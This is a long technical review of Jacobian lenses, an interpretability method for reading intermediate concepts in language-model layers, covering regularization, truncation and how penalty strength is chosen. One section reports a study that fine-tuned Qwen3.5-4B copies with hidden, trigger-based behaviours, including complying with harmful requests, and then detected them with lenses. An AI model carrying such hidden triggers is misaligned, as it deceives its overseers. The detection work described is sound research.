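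Fitting the lens on more prompts is an alternative to shrinkage, and it takes little compute on a small model. In the post, fitting a lens on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on a single GPU. Adding prompts also avoids the bias that a shrinkage target introduces.

Noise does more damage to the weak singular directions of a lens than to the strong ones. Ostrow and colleagues use a result called Wedin's theorem to bound how far context-specific responses can turn the leading singular directions, and the same bound applies to sampling error. If the error matrix has a largest singular value of $\varepsilon$, then the subspace of the top $k$ input directions turns by an angle $\theta$ with

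$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1} - \varepsilon},$$

provided that the gap $\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}$ is larger than $\varepsilon$.

For example, let the $k$-th singular value be $1/\sqrt{k}$ and let $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The gap between the first two singular values is 0.29, so noise can turn the top direction by at most about 2 degrees. The gap between the 100th and the 101st is only 0.0005, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Truncating to exactly 100 directions discards noise, but the directions it keeps could differ noticeably when the researcher changes the prompts.

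### Medians, outliers and the first few positions

Averages are sensitive to extreme values, and Gurnee and colleagues note that individual Jacobians sometimes have heavy tails. They considered several standard remedies:

- taking the median of each matrix entry across prompts instead of the mean;
- excluding positions where the residual stream is unusually large;
- excluding prompts whose Jacobian is unusually large;
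- excluding the first several positions of each sequence.

Five versions of the lens, each computed with means and with medians, gave fairly consistent results on Sonnet 4.5. The version that used the mean and took derivatives at the second-to-last layer was slightly better at recovering intermediates. In separate tests, leaving out the first several tokens brought no meaningful improvement, and neither did leaving out positions where the next token was not a word or number.

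A median is also the wrong estimate if rare effects matter. Suppose an entry of the Jacobian is 1 in a tenth of prompts and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 0.1 but its median is 0, so the median lens would omit this effect no matter how many prompts were used. The median might still be preferable if the occasional large values came from a few abnormal positions, but excluding those positions would be more targeted.

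In the failed replication on GPT-2, excluding early positions when fitting the lens greatly improved the results in early layers. There, the mean of the median ranks for the model's own next token was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with the first 16 skipped, and 408 with the first 32 skipped. Increasing the corpus from 30 sequences to 150 had left the results essentially unchanged, although it should have cut the typical sampling error by more than half.

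We would expect this if the problem was bias. The attention sinks at the start of a text are present in every sequence, so averaging over more sequences reproduces their effect instead of removing it. Skipping them improved the Jacobian-based lens, but it still did worse than the logit lens, which ranked the correct token between 1 and 43.

It is unclear why the same change helped a lot in GPT-2 but only a little in Sonnet 4.5. The models differ greatly in size, and the tests differed too, since Gurnee and colleagues mainly looked for intermediates. They also don't say exactly how many positions they skipped.

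The last position of a sequence can distort the estimate more subtly. A vector there can affect only the final-layer vector at the same position, and the residual stream carries it forward almost unchanged. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection on Hugging Face, excludes this position because it would add a spurious contribution close to the identity matrix. That contribution would act like a small, unintended shrinkage towards the logit lens. The collection also averages within each prompt before averaging across prompts, so that long prompts do not count more than short ones.

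### The choice of text

More data from the same source reduces sampling noise but does not correct the bias from using the wrong source. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two problems by fitting Jacobian lenses to the open model Ministral-3-8B on different corpora and applying them to the same activations. At one layer, lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed about the top token for at most 10 percent of prompts, while one fitted on English and one fitted on Chinese disagreed for every prompt.

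Disagreement between lenses for the same language roughly measures sampling noise. The much larger disagreement between languages reflects a real difference in what the lenses average over. An English lens and a Chinese lens can each estimate its own average precisely, and adding prompts to both would not make them agree. On another model, Qwen3.5-9B, disagreement between English and German Jacobian lenses reached 87 percent.

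Regularization did not remove this dependence on the text. He et al. also fitted regression lenses with a ridge penalty on Qwen3.5-9B, and the versions fitted on English and Chinese text disagreed on up to 94 percent of prompts. The ridge penalty may contribute to the disagreement, since its filter factors depend on the activation covariance, which changes with the text.

Some of the disagreement between lenses may be in wording more than meaning. He and colleagues broke each token's row of the unembedding matrix into a small number of features that tokens share. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the top tokens from the English and German lenses got their scores mainly from the same feature in 81 percent of prompts. For English and Chinese lenses on Ministral, the figure was as high as 78 percent. Two lenses might therefore give similar answers about what a model is representing, even though the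 language it appears to be "thinking" in could be whichever one the corpus favors.

A score computed from a lens can also be much more stable than the lens's top token. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) defines a metric that uses the J-lens to compare a model's internal states across questions. Changing the corpus barely affected how the metric ranked items, with rank correlations between 0.964 and 0.990. This is consistent with the language experiment, because a metric can rank items in the same order even when the individual words from the lens change. The corpora may also have been more alike than those in the language experiment.

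### Errors that more data cannot remove

Even with unlimited text, a J-lens would still be a single matrix approximating a nonlinear function, so some error would remain. *Anthropic's J-Lens* calls this minimum error a bias floor. Comparing lenses computed from two halves of a corpus cannot reveal it, because both lenses share the same bias, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measures two such biases at each layer of Qwen3-8B. One is the curvature error $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2$, the average squared error that remains after fitting the best affine map. The other is the gap between that map's slope, $W^*$, and the average Jacobian. This gap arises when the activations are not Gaussian. Both biases are smaller in layers closer to the output, which supports the paper's explanation for the J-lens's poor results in early layers.

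The paper then combines them into a total bias:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \lVert W^* - J\rVert^2.$$

This sum has no clear meaning, because the first term measures an error in the output and the second measures the size of a matrix. Changing the units of the activations changes the second term without changing any prediction. The prediction error from reduced-rank regression, with $J$ as the lens, puts both parts in the same units:

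$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \lVert (W^* - J)\,C^{1/2}\rVert^2.$$

Suppose again that $f(x) = x^3$, with $x$ equal to +1 or −1. The regression slope is 1 and the average derivative is 3. A straight line fits the two points perfectly, so the curvature error is 0 and both formulas give a total of 4. If we multiply the activation by 10 and divide by 10 inside the function before cubing, the slopes become 0.1 and 0.3. The paper's total falls to 0.04, although the lens's predictions don't change. The second formula still gives 4 because the variance has risen from 1 to 100.

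We can therefore learn from how each bias changes across layers, but we can't tell from their sum which one is larger. The second bias counts as an error only if the goal is to predict the output from recorded activations.

Averaging itself also introduces bias. When Ostrow and colleagues average $N$ matrices with steep spectra, the result has a flat spectrum, and the variance of its singular values falls in proportion to $1/N$. More data therefore makes the flat spectrum more precise without removing the bias.

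Mackey and colleagues measured how much averaging degrades the readouts by replacing the averaged Jacobian with the exact one for each activation. They compared the resulting readouts with the model's output and counted how often a known intermediate or related concept appeared among the top ten tokens.

| Model | KL from output, averaged | KL from output, exact | In top ten, averaged | In top ten, exact |
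|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 10.43 | 6.76 | 40.7% | 41.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7.30 | 4.13 | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 4.72 | 3.33 | 60.4% | 48.3% |

The exact Jacobian was closer to the output in all three models, but the averaged Jacobian recovered more concepts in OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2, and almost as many in Qwen-2.5. Mackey and colleagues suggest that details of the particular context add noise to the exact Jacobian. This variation would then help predict the output but make concepts harder to find.

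The result also depends on the task. On arithmetic problems in Qwen-2.5, the exact Jacobian gave the intermediate result a median rank of 1, compared with 35 for the average Jacobian. On the multilingual test, the exact Jacobian did worse, with a median rank of 53 compared with 6 for the average. If a concept's effects cancel in the average, adding more text would not restore it, but changing which Jacobians are averaged might. For example, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* keeps only the strongest pairs of positions.

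### Where variance reduction could help

Shrinkage helps a J-lens most when text is scarce. For example, someone with only ten passages in a rare language could shrink the lens for that language towards one from a larger English corpus. But the formula for $\alpha$ would give the English lens little weight if the two languages' averages were far apart, and the disagreement between English and Chinese lenses suggests they might be.

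Regularization might also help in early layers, where sampling error is larger. But the identity is a poor target there, so $B^2$ is also large and the best $\alpha$ may still be small. The lens from a slightly later layer would probably be a closer target. It would need to be estimated from different prompts, because the formula assumes a fixed target, and using the same prompts would correlate its errors with those of the lens being regularized.

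Regression lenses need variance reduction much more than averaged Jacobians do. A single prompt gives an estimate of every entry of the Jacobian. A regression lens fitted by least squares to ten prompts of 128 tokens has only 1,280 activations to fit, so in a model with 4,096 coordinates, infinitely many matrices fit equally well, and selecting one requires a penalty or some other rule.

With 1,000 prompts there are 128,000 activations, so the least-squares solution can be unique. If the activations were independent, estimating the matrix would increase the prediction error by about 3.2 percent of the noise variance ($4{,}096/128{,}000$). The true figure is probably higher, because activations in the same text resemble one another. The 3.2 percent estimate also understates the error in the matrix itself, because errors along low-variance directions barely affect predictions.

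## Do the modified lenses tried so far read layers more faithfully?

The most direct test would be to vary the strength of a ridge penalty on one J-lens, or the number of singular directions the lens keeps, and measure how often it recovers known intermediates and whether edits along its lens vectors work. None of the experiments below fully runs this test. Some change which Jacobians are averaged or how they are weighted, and others restrict the directions the lens can read. Most score readouts without intervening on the model, so they are indirect evidence about what a penalty would do.

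### How good is the unmodified lens?

A penalty with the identity as its target pulls the J-lens towards the logit lens, so it matters which of the two is better. The J-lens did worst in *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on 60 held-out prompts. In GPT-2 medium (355 million), it did better at one of 23 layers, where the two lenses' ranks differed by one.

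These tests scored only the model's own next token. A second test in the same post is stronger evidence because it scored tokens slightly later in the text, where the J-lens should do well because it averages over future positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the logit lens led by 8 to 9 nats on each of the next five tokens. A gap of 8 nats means that the J-lens gave the token about 1/3,000 of the probability that the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the fifth. It was smaller than in GPT-2 small at every distance, although the post describes the gap as widening with scale.

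Neither test measures whether a lens finds intermediate concepts, and both models are very small by current standards. The post also points out that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Keeping just the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries made the J-lens "win" at seven layers, but only because it then returned filler such as commas.

*JLence*, a code repository that reimplements the J-lens for four open models, suggests that model size affects how the J-lens compares with the logit lens, even for next-token prediction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well as or better than the J-lens in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens's top token at layer 19 matched the model's own top token 11 percent of the time, against 3 percent for the logit lens. In Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens matched the model's top token 11 to 14 percent of the time from layer 19 to layer 26, against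 6 to 8 percent for the logit lens, but the logit lens did better nearer the output.

The best comparison of recovery comes from Mackey and colleagues, who ran the J-lens and the logit lens on 371 items from Gurnee and colleagues' six test sets. They recorded the best rank a correct concept reached in any tested layer. On two-hop questions, the J-lens had a better median rank than the logit lens in all three models: 5 against 196 in Qwen-2.5 7B, 28 against 38 in OLMo-2 7B, and 23 against 69 in Llama-3.2 3B. On arithmetic, the logit lens was ahead in Qwen (3 against 35) and OLMo-2 (1 against 11). Over all six tasks, the J-lens led clearly only in Qwen.

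Moving a J-lens towards the logit lens could therefore improve an average score while making the lens worse at two-hop questions. Better next-token prediction would be even weaker evidence about recovery.

### Adding a multiple of the identity

The blog post *Anthropic's J-Lens* comes closest to testing a penalty on the J-lens matrix itself. Its author replaced $J$ with $J + \lambda I$ in GPT-2 medium. After normalization, this gives the same readout as the direct penalty on the Jacobians with the identity as its target.

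The unmodified J-lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. The post attributes this to a few strong directions in the matrix, which had about ten times the gain of the residual pathway and favored punctuation and grammatical words over content words. Adding $\lambda$ times the identity to the matrix reduces such imbalances. If the matrix stretched directions without rotating them, $\lambda = 8$ would change gains of 10 and 1 to 18 and 9, reducing their ratio from 10 to 2.

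Next-token scores rose steadily with $\lambda$ at every layer. We'd expect this when the logit lens, which is the limit as $\lambda$ grows, scores better than the starting point. But at layer 12, the blend scored 0.294, higher than the logit lens at 0.275. If this result holds up, the best lens at that layer is neither endpoint, and the score must fall at larger values of $\lambda$.

This evidence is weak, however. The post warns that some of its samples contain only 32 items. A proportion near 0.28 estimated from 32 independent items has a standard error of about 0.08, four times the difference between the two lenses. Comparing both lenses on the same items would be more precise. The post concludes that practitioners "must regularise the raw Jacobian", but it tested only one small model on one next-token metric, and it didn't include known intermediates or edits.

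The same post examined whether a lower-rank matrix could replace the J-lens. Depending on the layer, capturing 90 percent of the spectral variance took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, so truncated SVD would save little computation in this model. The post did not compare readouts at different ranks, so we don't know whether discarding the remaining dimensions would make the readouts better or worse.

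### Averaging only the strongest Jacobians

Energy filtering is a kind of hard thresholding, but it drops whole Jacobians instead of singular directions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* defines the energy of a pair of positions as the squared size of the Jacobian between them,

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rVert^2,$$

and builds the lens only from the pairs with the most energy. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs holds most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one nearby. Others share a single influential position that affects, or responds to, many others.

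The paper compares seven lenses, all fitted to the same 200 examples. The recall score is the number of layer-position pairs at which a known intermediate is among the top ten tokens. The next-token prediction score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, at which the true next token ranks first.

| Pairs kept | Next-token layers | Recall, all six tasks | Recall, two-hop | Recall, multilingual |
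|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 | 16.58 | 40.07 |
| Top 50% | 0.98 | 18.60 | 15.58 | 38.53 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 | 16.35 | 48.40 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 | 15.78 | 47.38 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 | 13.26 | 31.56 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 | 13.28 | 33.61 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 | 16.75 | 30.44 |

Keeping the top 20 percent raises average recall by 18 percent, while keeping only the top 1 percent lowers it by 12 percent. Recall rises by about a third for arithmetic, typos and unstated associations, and by a fifth for multilingual prompts, but every level of filtering lowers it for two-hop questions. The lens that leaves out each position's effect on itself scores best on two-hop questions but worst on average.

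The filter can matter only if the weak pairs it removes have effects in common. If their effects were unrelated, they would mostly cancel in an average over so many pairs, and removing them would change little. So the paper's description of the weaker pairs as noise doesn't explain why filtering them out would matter.

Suppose a fifth of the Jacobians are six times as large as the rest. That fifth holds 90 percent of the energy, because energy is a squared quantity. But if all the Jacobians pointed the same way, the smaller ones would still supply 40 percent of the average. Removing the smaller ones changes what the lens estimates, so the gain is probably not a reduction in sampling error. This fits the evidence that a J-lens has little sampling error left after a few hundred prompts.

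The recall score has a weakness too. It counts every appearance of the right concept, even at positions where the model may not be using it, and it doesn't penalize wrong concepts elsewhere in the list. A lens that listed "Mars" at every position after the planet's description would score higher than one that listed it only where the model looks up the color. Swapping concepts along the filtered lens vectors could distinguish these lenses, but the paper reports no interventions.

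### Reweighting clusters of Jacobians

The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey also changes the average, but it uses labeled examples to decide how. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe how it works. An algorithm first sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar vectors. Averaging the Jacobians within each cluster gives eight matrices $J_{\ell,i}$, and the lens is a weighted sum of them:

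$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights, which can be negative, so that the lens reveals the intermediate step on tasks where that step is known, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. They also replace ordinary backpropagation with layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses modified rules to trace an output back through the network. This is meant to stop noise from building up as it passes through the normalization steps and gated layers.

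The sum would be the usual J-lens if each weight equaled its cluster's share of the activations and the backward pass were the ordinary one. The method can therefore be seen as a heavily restricted supervised lens that fits only eight numbers per layer, instead of the millions in an unrestricted matrix.

Negative weights let the lens cancel effects that the clusters share. For example, suppose that half of the activations belong to a cluster with Jacobian $S + N$ and the other half to a cluster with Jacobian $N$, where $N$ promotes the same irrelevant tokens everywhere. The ordinary average is $S/2 + N$. Weights of 1 and −1 give $S$ alone. But a small change $\delta$ to the activation still shifts the output by $(S/2 + N)\delta$ on average, not by $S\delta$. A J++-lens may therefore be better at revealing a concept and worse at predicting what an edit will do.

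Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the lenses on a problem with known answers. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviors, such as bringing up whales. They used the difference between the old and new weights to extract the main directions that fine-tuning had taught each copy to write into the residual stream, then decoded these directions with each lens. A good lens should rank words that name the behavior near the top.

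In the results below, the overall rank comes from one list combining all layers, and the median rank describes a typical single layer. Lower is better for both.

| Hidden behavior | Overall: logit lens | Overall: J-lens | Overall: J++-lens | Median: logit lens | Median: J-lens | Median: J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions whales after a trigger | 28 | 43 | 1 | 48 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 158 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
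| Complies with harmful requests | 11 | 14 | 7 | 10.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Takes a negative view of one person | 31 | 85 | 20 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The J-lens did better than the logit lens in a typical layer but worse overall, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens largely avoided this, as we would expect if its weights cancel effects that the clusters share. It beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the J-lens in 11.

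More text cannot explain this advantage, since the J++-lens used 64 prompts and the J-lens used 300. Overfitting is also unlikely to explain it, because the tasks that set the weights were unrelated to the hidden behaviors. But the clusters, the fitted weights and the modified backward pass all changed at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

The advantage was less consistent when the lenses decoded differences between the two models' activations on ordinary text. For the triggered whale behavior, the overall rank improved from 131 with the logit lens to 22 with the J-lens and 2 with the J++-lens. For compliance with harmful requests, the logit lens did best, at 1,540, compared with 4,389 for the J-lens and 3,731 for the J++-lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not steer the models along any of these directions, so they tested whether the lenses could recover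 the behaviors but not whether the directions control them.

### Restricting the lens to the activation manifold

Penalizing off-manifold directions should help if those directions mostly add noise. Mackey and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by averaging only the on-manifold (tangent) part of each Jacobian. This resembles truncated SVD, but this method discards directions based on geometry instead of singular value, and the discarded directions vary between activations.

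The restricted lens was much worse. The median best ranks over all 371 test items were:

| Model | Logit lens | Full J-lens | On-manifold part only | Off-manifold part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 39 | 24 | 84 | 46 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 10 | 14 | 125 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 6 | 5 | 34 | 6 |

With the restricted lens, the share of items with a correct concept in the top ten fell from 40 to 27 percent in Qwen, from 48 to 19 percent in OLMo-2, and from 60 to 37 percent in Llama. The lens did improve the median rank on arithmetic in Qwen, from 35 to 7, but it worsened the median rank on typos in OLMo-2 from 3 to 964.

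Cancellation explains at least some of this. At layer 24 of Qwen, the on-manifold part made up 46 percent of the size of a typical Jacobian, but only 16 percent of the averaged Jacobian. Sampling error may also contribute, since fitting the restricted lens to more text noticeably improved it in Qwen. Shrinkage might therefore help this lens more than it would help an ordinary J-lens, which already does well with few prompts.

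A hard version of the filtered J-lens, which discards the off-manifold part of the activation and then applies the full J-lens, worked better. The share of items with a correct concept in the top ten rose from 41 to 55 percent in Qwen, but fell from 51 to 42 percent in OLMo-2 and from 60 to 57 percent in Llama. For two-hop questions, the median rank improved from 5 to 3 in Qwen, but worsened from 15 to 29 in OLMo-2 and from 16 to 23 in Llama.

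The average of the six tasks' median ranks overstates how well this filter worked. It improved in all three models, but one task dominates it. On unstated associations in OLMo-2, the median rank went from about 1,460 to 945, which outweighs the changes on all the other tasks, even though someone reading the list still wouldn't see a concept at rank 945.

Mackey and colleagues also varied a ridge factor and scored the result on known intermediates. But the ridge was in the definition of distance, not in the lens. They measured distances in Llama's activation space with the matrix

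$$G \propto (C + \lambda c I)^{-1},$$

where $c$ is the average variance per dimension. This gives more weight to directions in which activations rarely vary, and it changes how each Jacobian splits into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The covariance came from 3,200 activations per layer, barely more than Llama's 3,072 coordinates, so without the ridge term the inverse would have been very unstable.

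Mackey and colleagues report results for $\lambda = 0.01$, which they chose because it most improved the off-manifold part. With ordinary distances, the off-manifold part alone put a correct concept in the top ten for 54 percent of items. With the ridge-adjusted distances, it did so for 62 percent, slightly above the full lens's 60 percent, while the on-manifold part fell from 39 to 16 percent. The small lead over the full lens may partly reflect the choice of $\lambda$.

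In all three models, the off-manifold part of the lens recovered more than the on-manifold part, which is evidence against treating off-manifold directions as noise. But recovery alone can't show that the off-manifold part is trustworthy, because Mackey and colleagues also found that a model's J-lens readout can change while its outputs stay almost the same.

Gurnee and colleagues' template lens has a ridge term in the readout itself, but it still sometimes skips to the answer. A ridge term can't make a lens distinguish a concept the model is using from one that merely tends to occur in the same places.

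### Truncating and reweighting directions

The clearest comparison of truncation with other kinds of weighting comes from vision. The image encoder in *JLD*, DINOv2-S, has early features with 384 coordinates. The paper's starting point is the matrix

$$M = \mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J],$$

which measures how strongly the encoder's output responds to each feature direction. Because the Jacobians are squared before averaging, responses with opposite signs don't cancel as they would in a J-lens.

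The published lens keeps the 64 directions with the strongest response and gives them equal weight. The paper compares this with three alternatives, scoring each by how well the distances between images correlate with human ratings of their similarity:

| Directions kept | Weights | CSIQ | KADID-10k (development) | TID2013 | KADID-10k (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 64 | Equal | 0.956 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.870 |
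| All 384 | By response | 0.946 | 0.848 | 0.859 | 0.845 |
| Top 64 | By response | 0.934 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.830 |
| All 384 | Equal | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.670 | 0.718 |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of truncation. When the weights follow the encoder's response, dropping the weaker 320 directions lowers the correlation on three of the four datasets and leaves it unchanged on the fourth. Truncation helps only when the weights are equal, where nothing else stops weak directions from counting as much as strong ones. The corresponding change to a J-lens would set its largest singular values to 1 and the rest to 0, unlike ordinary truncated SVD, which keeps the largest values as they are.

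When the weights are equal, the average correlation on the development data peaks at 0.913 with 64 directions and falls to 0.782 with all 384. Choosing directions by their variance instead of by the encoder's response gives at most 0.883.

Human similarity ratings don't measure faithfulness, because an encoder could respond to differences that people ignore. A smaller experiment in the paper tests faithfulness more directly. It used 153 slight changes to images and compared the change in the early features with the change in the encoder's output. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 when the change in features was measured through the lens, and 0.15 when it was measured on the raw features. The lens therefore picks out changes that affect the output, but the paper doesn't repeat this test with other weights or ranks.

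Truncation has a longer history in editing. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over a few examples of one relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. They approximated the model's output for a subject $s$ by

$$\beta W s + b,$$

where $W$ is the average Jacobian, $b$ is a constant vector and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The scale factor matters here, unlike in a J-lens readout, because it changes the size of $Ws$ relative to $b$.

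To change the model's answer from $o$ to $o'$, they altered the subject's representation by $W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$, where $W^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank inverse of $W$. Truncation helps here because it leaves out the terms that divide by the smallest singular values. The method can also be tested causally, by checking whether an edit changes the answer. But a J-lens readout doesn't divide by singular values, so the benefit of truncation may not carry over.

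### Do the leading directions control behavior?

In an experiment that bears on truncated SVD, *JLence* removed the 40 leading SVD directions of the J-lens from the activations at layers 15 to 32 of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. If the leading directions carried the model's intermediate reasoning, removing them should have harmed multi-step reasoning much more than removing random ones.

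Removing the leading directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 36 percent, and removing the random subspace reduced it by 32 percent. On tasks that need no intermediate steps, the reductions were 17 and 43 percent. The leading directions were thus less important than random ones for the simple tasks and hardly more important for reasoning. This experiment gives no reason to think that the model reasons with these 40 directions in particular, though a lens truncated to them might still give readable lists.

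Other edits in the repository suggest that the problem isn't specific to truncation. Swapping the lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed several models' answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. A question about Germany served as a control. Qwen2.5-7B's answer to it didn't change after the swap, but the Gemma model's changed from Berlin to Beijing, so the edit had affected more than France.

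Similarly, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed both the answer to a question about a Spanish passage's language and the continuation of the passage, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the continuation had stayed in Spanish. The author suggests that selective control appears only in much larger models, and notes that Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions to ablate by a different method.

Most of the modified language-model lenses come from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the same range in which these controls gave mixed results. Changing an answer in one of these models by a swap with a modified lens would not be enough to show that the lens was more faithful. The swap would also have to leave the model's answer about Germany's capital unchanged.

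## How should the strength of the penalty be chosen?

Researchers usually choose a penalty's strength by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error. Deciding what counts as error is the hard part for a lens. The standard rules are all based on how closely the fitted matrix reproduces its target, but a lens can match its target closely and still miss the model's intermediate steps.

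### Four standard rules

K-fold cross-validation divides the data into $k$ equal folds. For each candidate $\lambda$, it fits the lens on all but one fold, measures the error on the held-out fold, and repeats this until every fold has been held out once. It then picks the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error. This works with any loss, including the KL divergence used for the tuned lens, but it assumes that the held-out fold is independent of the others.

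Generalized cross-validation (GCV) estimates the same error without holding anything out. A lens fits its own training data too well, and GCV corrects for this according to how much freedom the lens had. For centered data and squared error,

$$\text{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert y_t - \hat y_t\rVert^2}{\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i\right)^2}, \qquad f_i = \frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda},$$

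where $\hat y_t$ is the lens's prediction for training activation $t$ and the $f_i$ are the ridge filter factors, computed from the sample covariance. Their sum is the effective number of directions that the lens uses. With 10,000 activations and filter factors that add up to 2,000, the denominator is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so GCV raises the training error by 56 percent.

*Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (Stark and Dörnemann, 2026) proves that, in a linear model with a single output, GCV picks a $\lambda$ whose prediction error exceeds that of the best $\lambda$ in a fixed range by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This holds even if the number of coordinates grows in proportion to $n$, but the proof requires independent samples.

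The L-curve plots the size of the fitted matrix against the fitting error, both on logarithmic scales, for a range of penalty strengths $\lambda$. Increasing $\lambda$ at first shrinks the matrix a lot while barely raising the error, but past some point it raises the error a lot with little further shrinkage. The rule is to choose the $\lambda$ at the corner between these two regimes. If the curve bends gradually, there is no clear corner, and many values of $\lambda$ are about equally defensible.

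The discrepancy principle picks the strongest penalty whose fitting error is no larger than the noise in the data, because a closer fit would only fit noise. This requires knowing the noise level. A CT scanner's operator can measure it by scanning the same object repeatedly, but running a language model twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from rounding. A regression lens's fitting error comes from the curvature of the later layers and from other token positions, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

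The noise level of a J-lens, its sampling variance $V$, can be measured by comparing lenses from two halves of the corpus. But choosing the penalty from $V$ by the discrepancy principle would shrink the lens too much. Suppose that $V = 1$ and that the lens lies at a squared distance of 100 from the identity. Shrinking the lens by a fraction $\alpha$ towards the identity moves it a squared distance of $100\alpha^2$. The principle allows this distance to reach $V$, so $\alpha = 0.1$, whereas the best value is about 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the expected squared error is $0.9^2 \times 1 + 0.1^2 \times 99 = 1.8$, compared with 1 for no shrinkage.

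### Splitting by document

Tokens from the same text are not independent, because they share a topic, language and style, and attention copies information between them. If one assigns tokens to ten folds at random, a held-out token from a 128-token passage has about 114 other tokens from that passage in the training set. A lens can then lower its held-out error by learning quirks of the passage, so weak penalties look better than they would on new text.

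GCV has a related problem with correlated samples. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, tested it on data whose correlations fade with distance in time. GCV predicted the error on new data correctly when the correlations were very short, but failed when they extended over about 100 samples. Earlier attempts to correct it gave estimates that were too low or too high. Atanasov and colleagues derive a version that works if the noise has the same correlations as the inputs. For a lens, the "noise" includes the effects of other token positions, and there is no reason to expect its correlations to match those of the activations.

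Holding out whole documents is simpler. The training tokens are still correlated with one another, but the test documents are new, so the measured error is a fair estimate of the error on new documents. Storing the data in chunks that cross document boundaries can undermine this. Belrose and colleagues joined documents and cut them into chunks of 2,048 tokens. They used separate slices of the data for training and evaluation, but someone who shuffled such chunks into folds could put parts of the same document in both the training and test sets.

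Documents may not be the only unit that matters when splitting data. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits ridge-penalized probes, which are classifiers that detect one concept in a layer's activations. On a dataset of true and false factual statements, RAPTOR beat a more elaborate method by 1.94 percentage points when the statements were split at random. When all statements about the same subject were kept together, the lead fell to 0.01 points. Leakage doesn't fully explain the change, because both methods became more accurate under the stricter split. RAPTOR rose from about 84 to 86 percent and its rival from about 82 to 86. Still, the choice of split affects whether RAPTOR looks better than its rival.

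### What agreement with the output rewards

Even with a perfect split, cross-validation optimizes only the chosen loss. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens shows how much the choice of loss matters.

They assembled six sets of prompts: two-hop questions, unstated associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typos. In each prompt the model has to compute a known intermediate concept, a single-token word that is neither in the input nor the predicted output. The researchers chose one token position per prompt and counted the intermediate as recovered at $k$ if it was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the recovery rates for many values of $k$ into one score, which equals 1 if the intermediate always ranks first.

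The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the lens at a period or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept.

Two further tests measured causal effects. The first removed the part of the activation along a lens's vector for the intermediate and measured how much the model's output changed. On two-hop tasks, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. The second swapped one intermediate for another and checked whether the model's top answer changed accordingly. J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often in all three model sizes tested.

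The order reversed when they measured agreement with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens agreed best at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Part of this reversal comes from how the test sets were built. They exclude prompts where the intermediate is also the output, so a lens that always reported the output would recover no intermediates. But that is a reasonable way to test for intermediates, and it can't explain the differences in causal effect.

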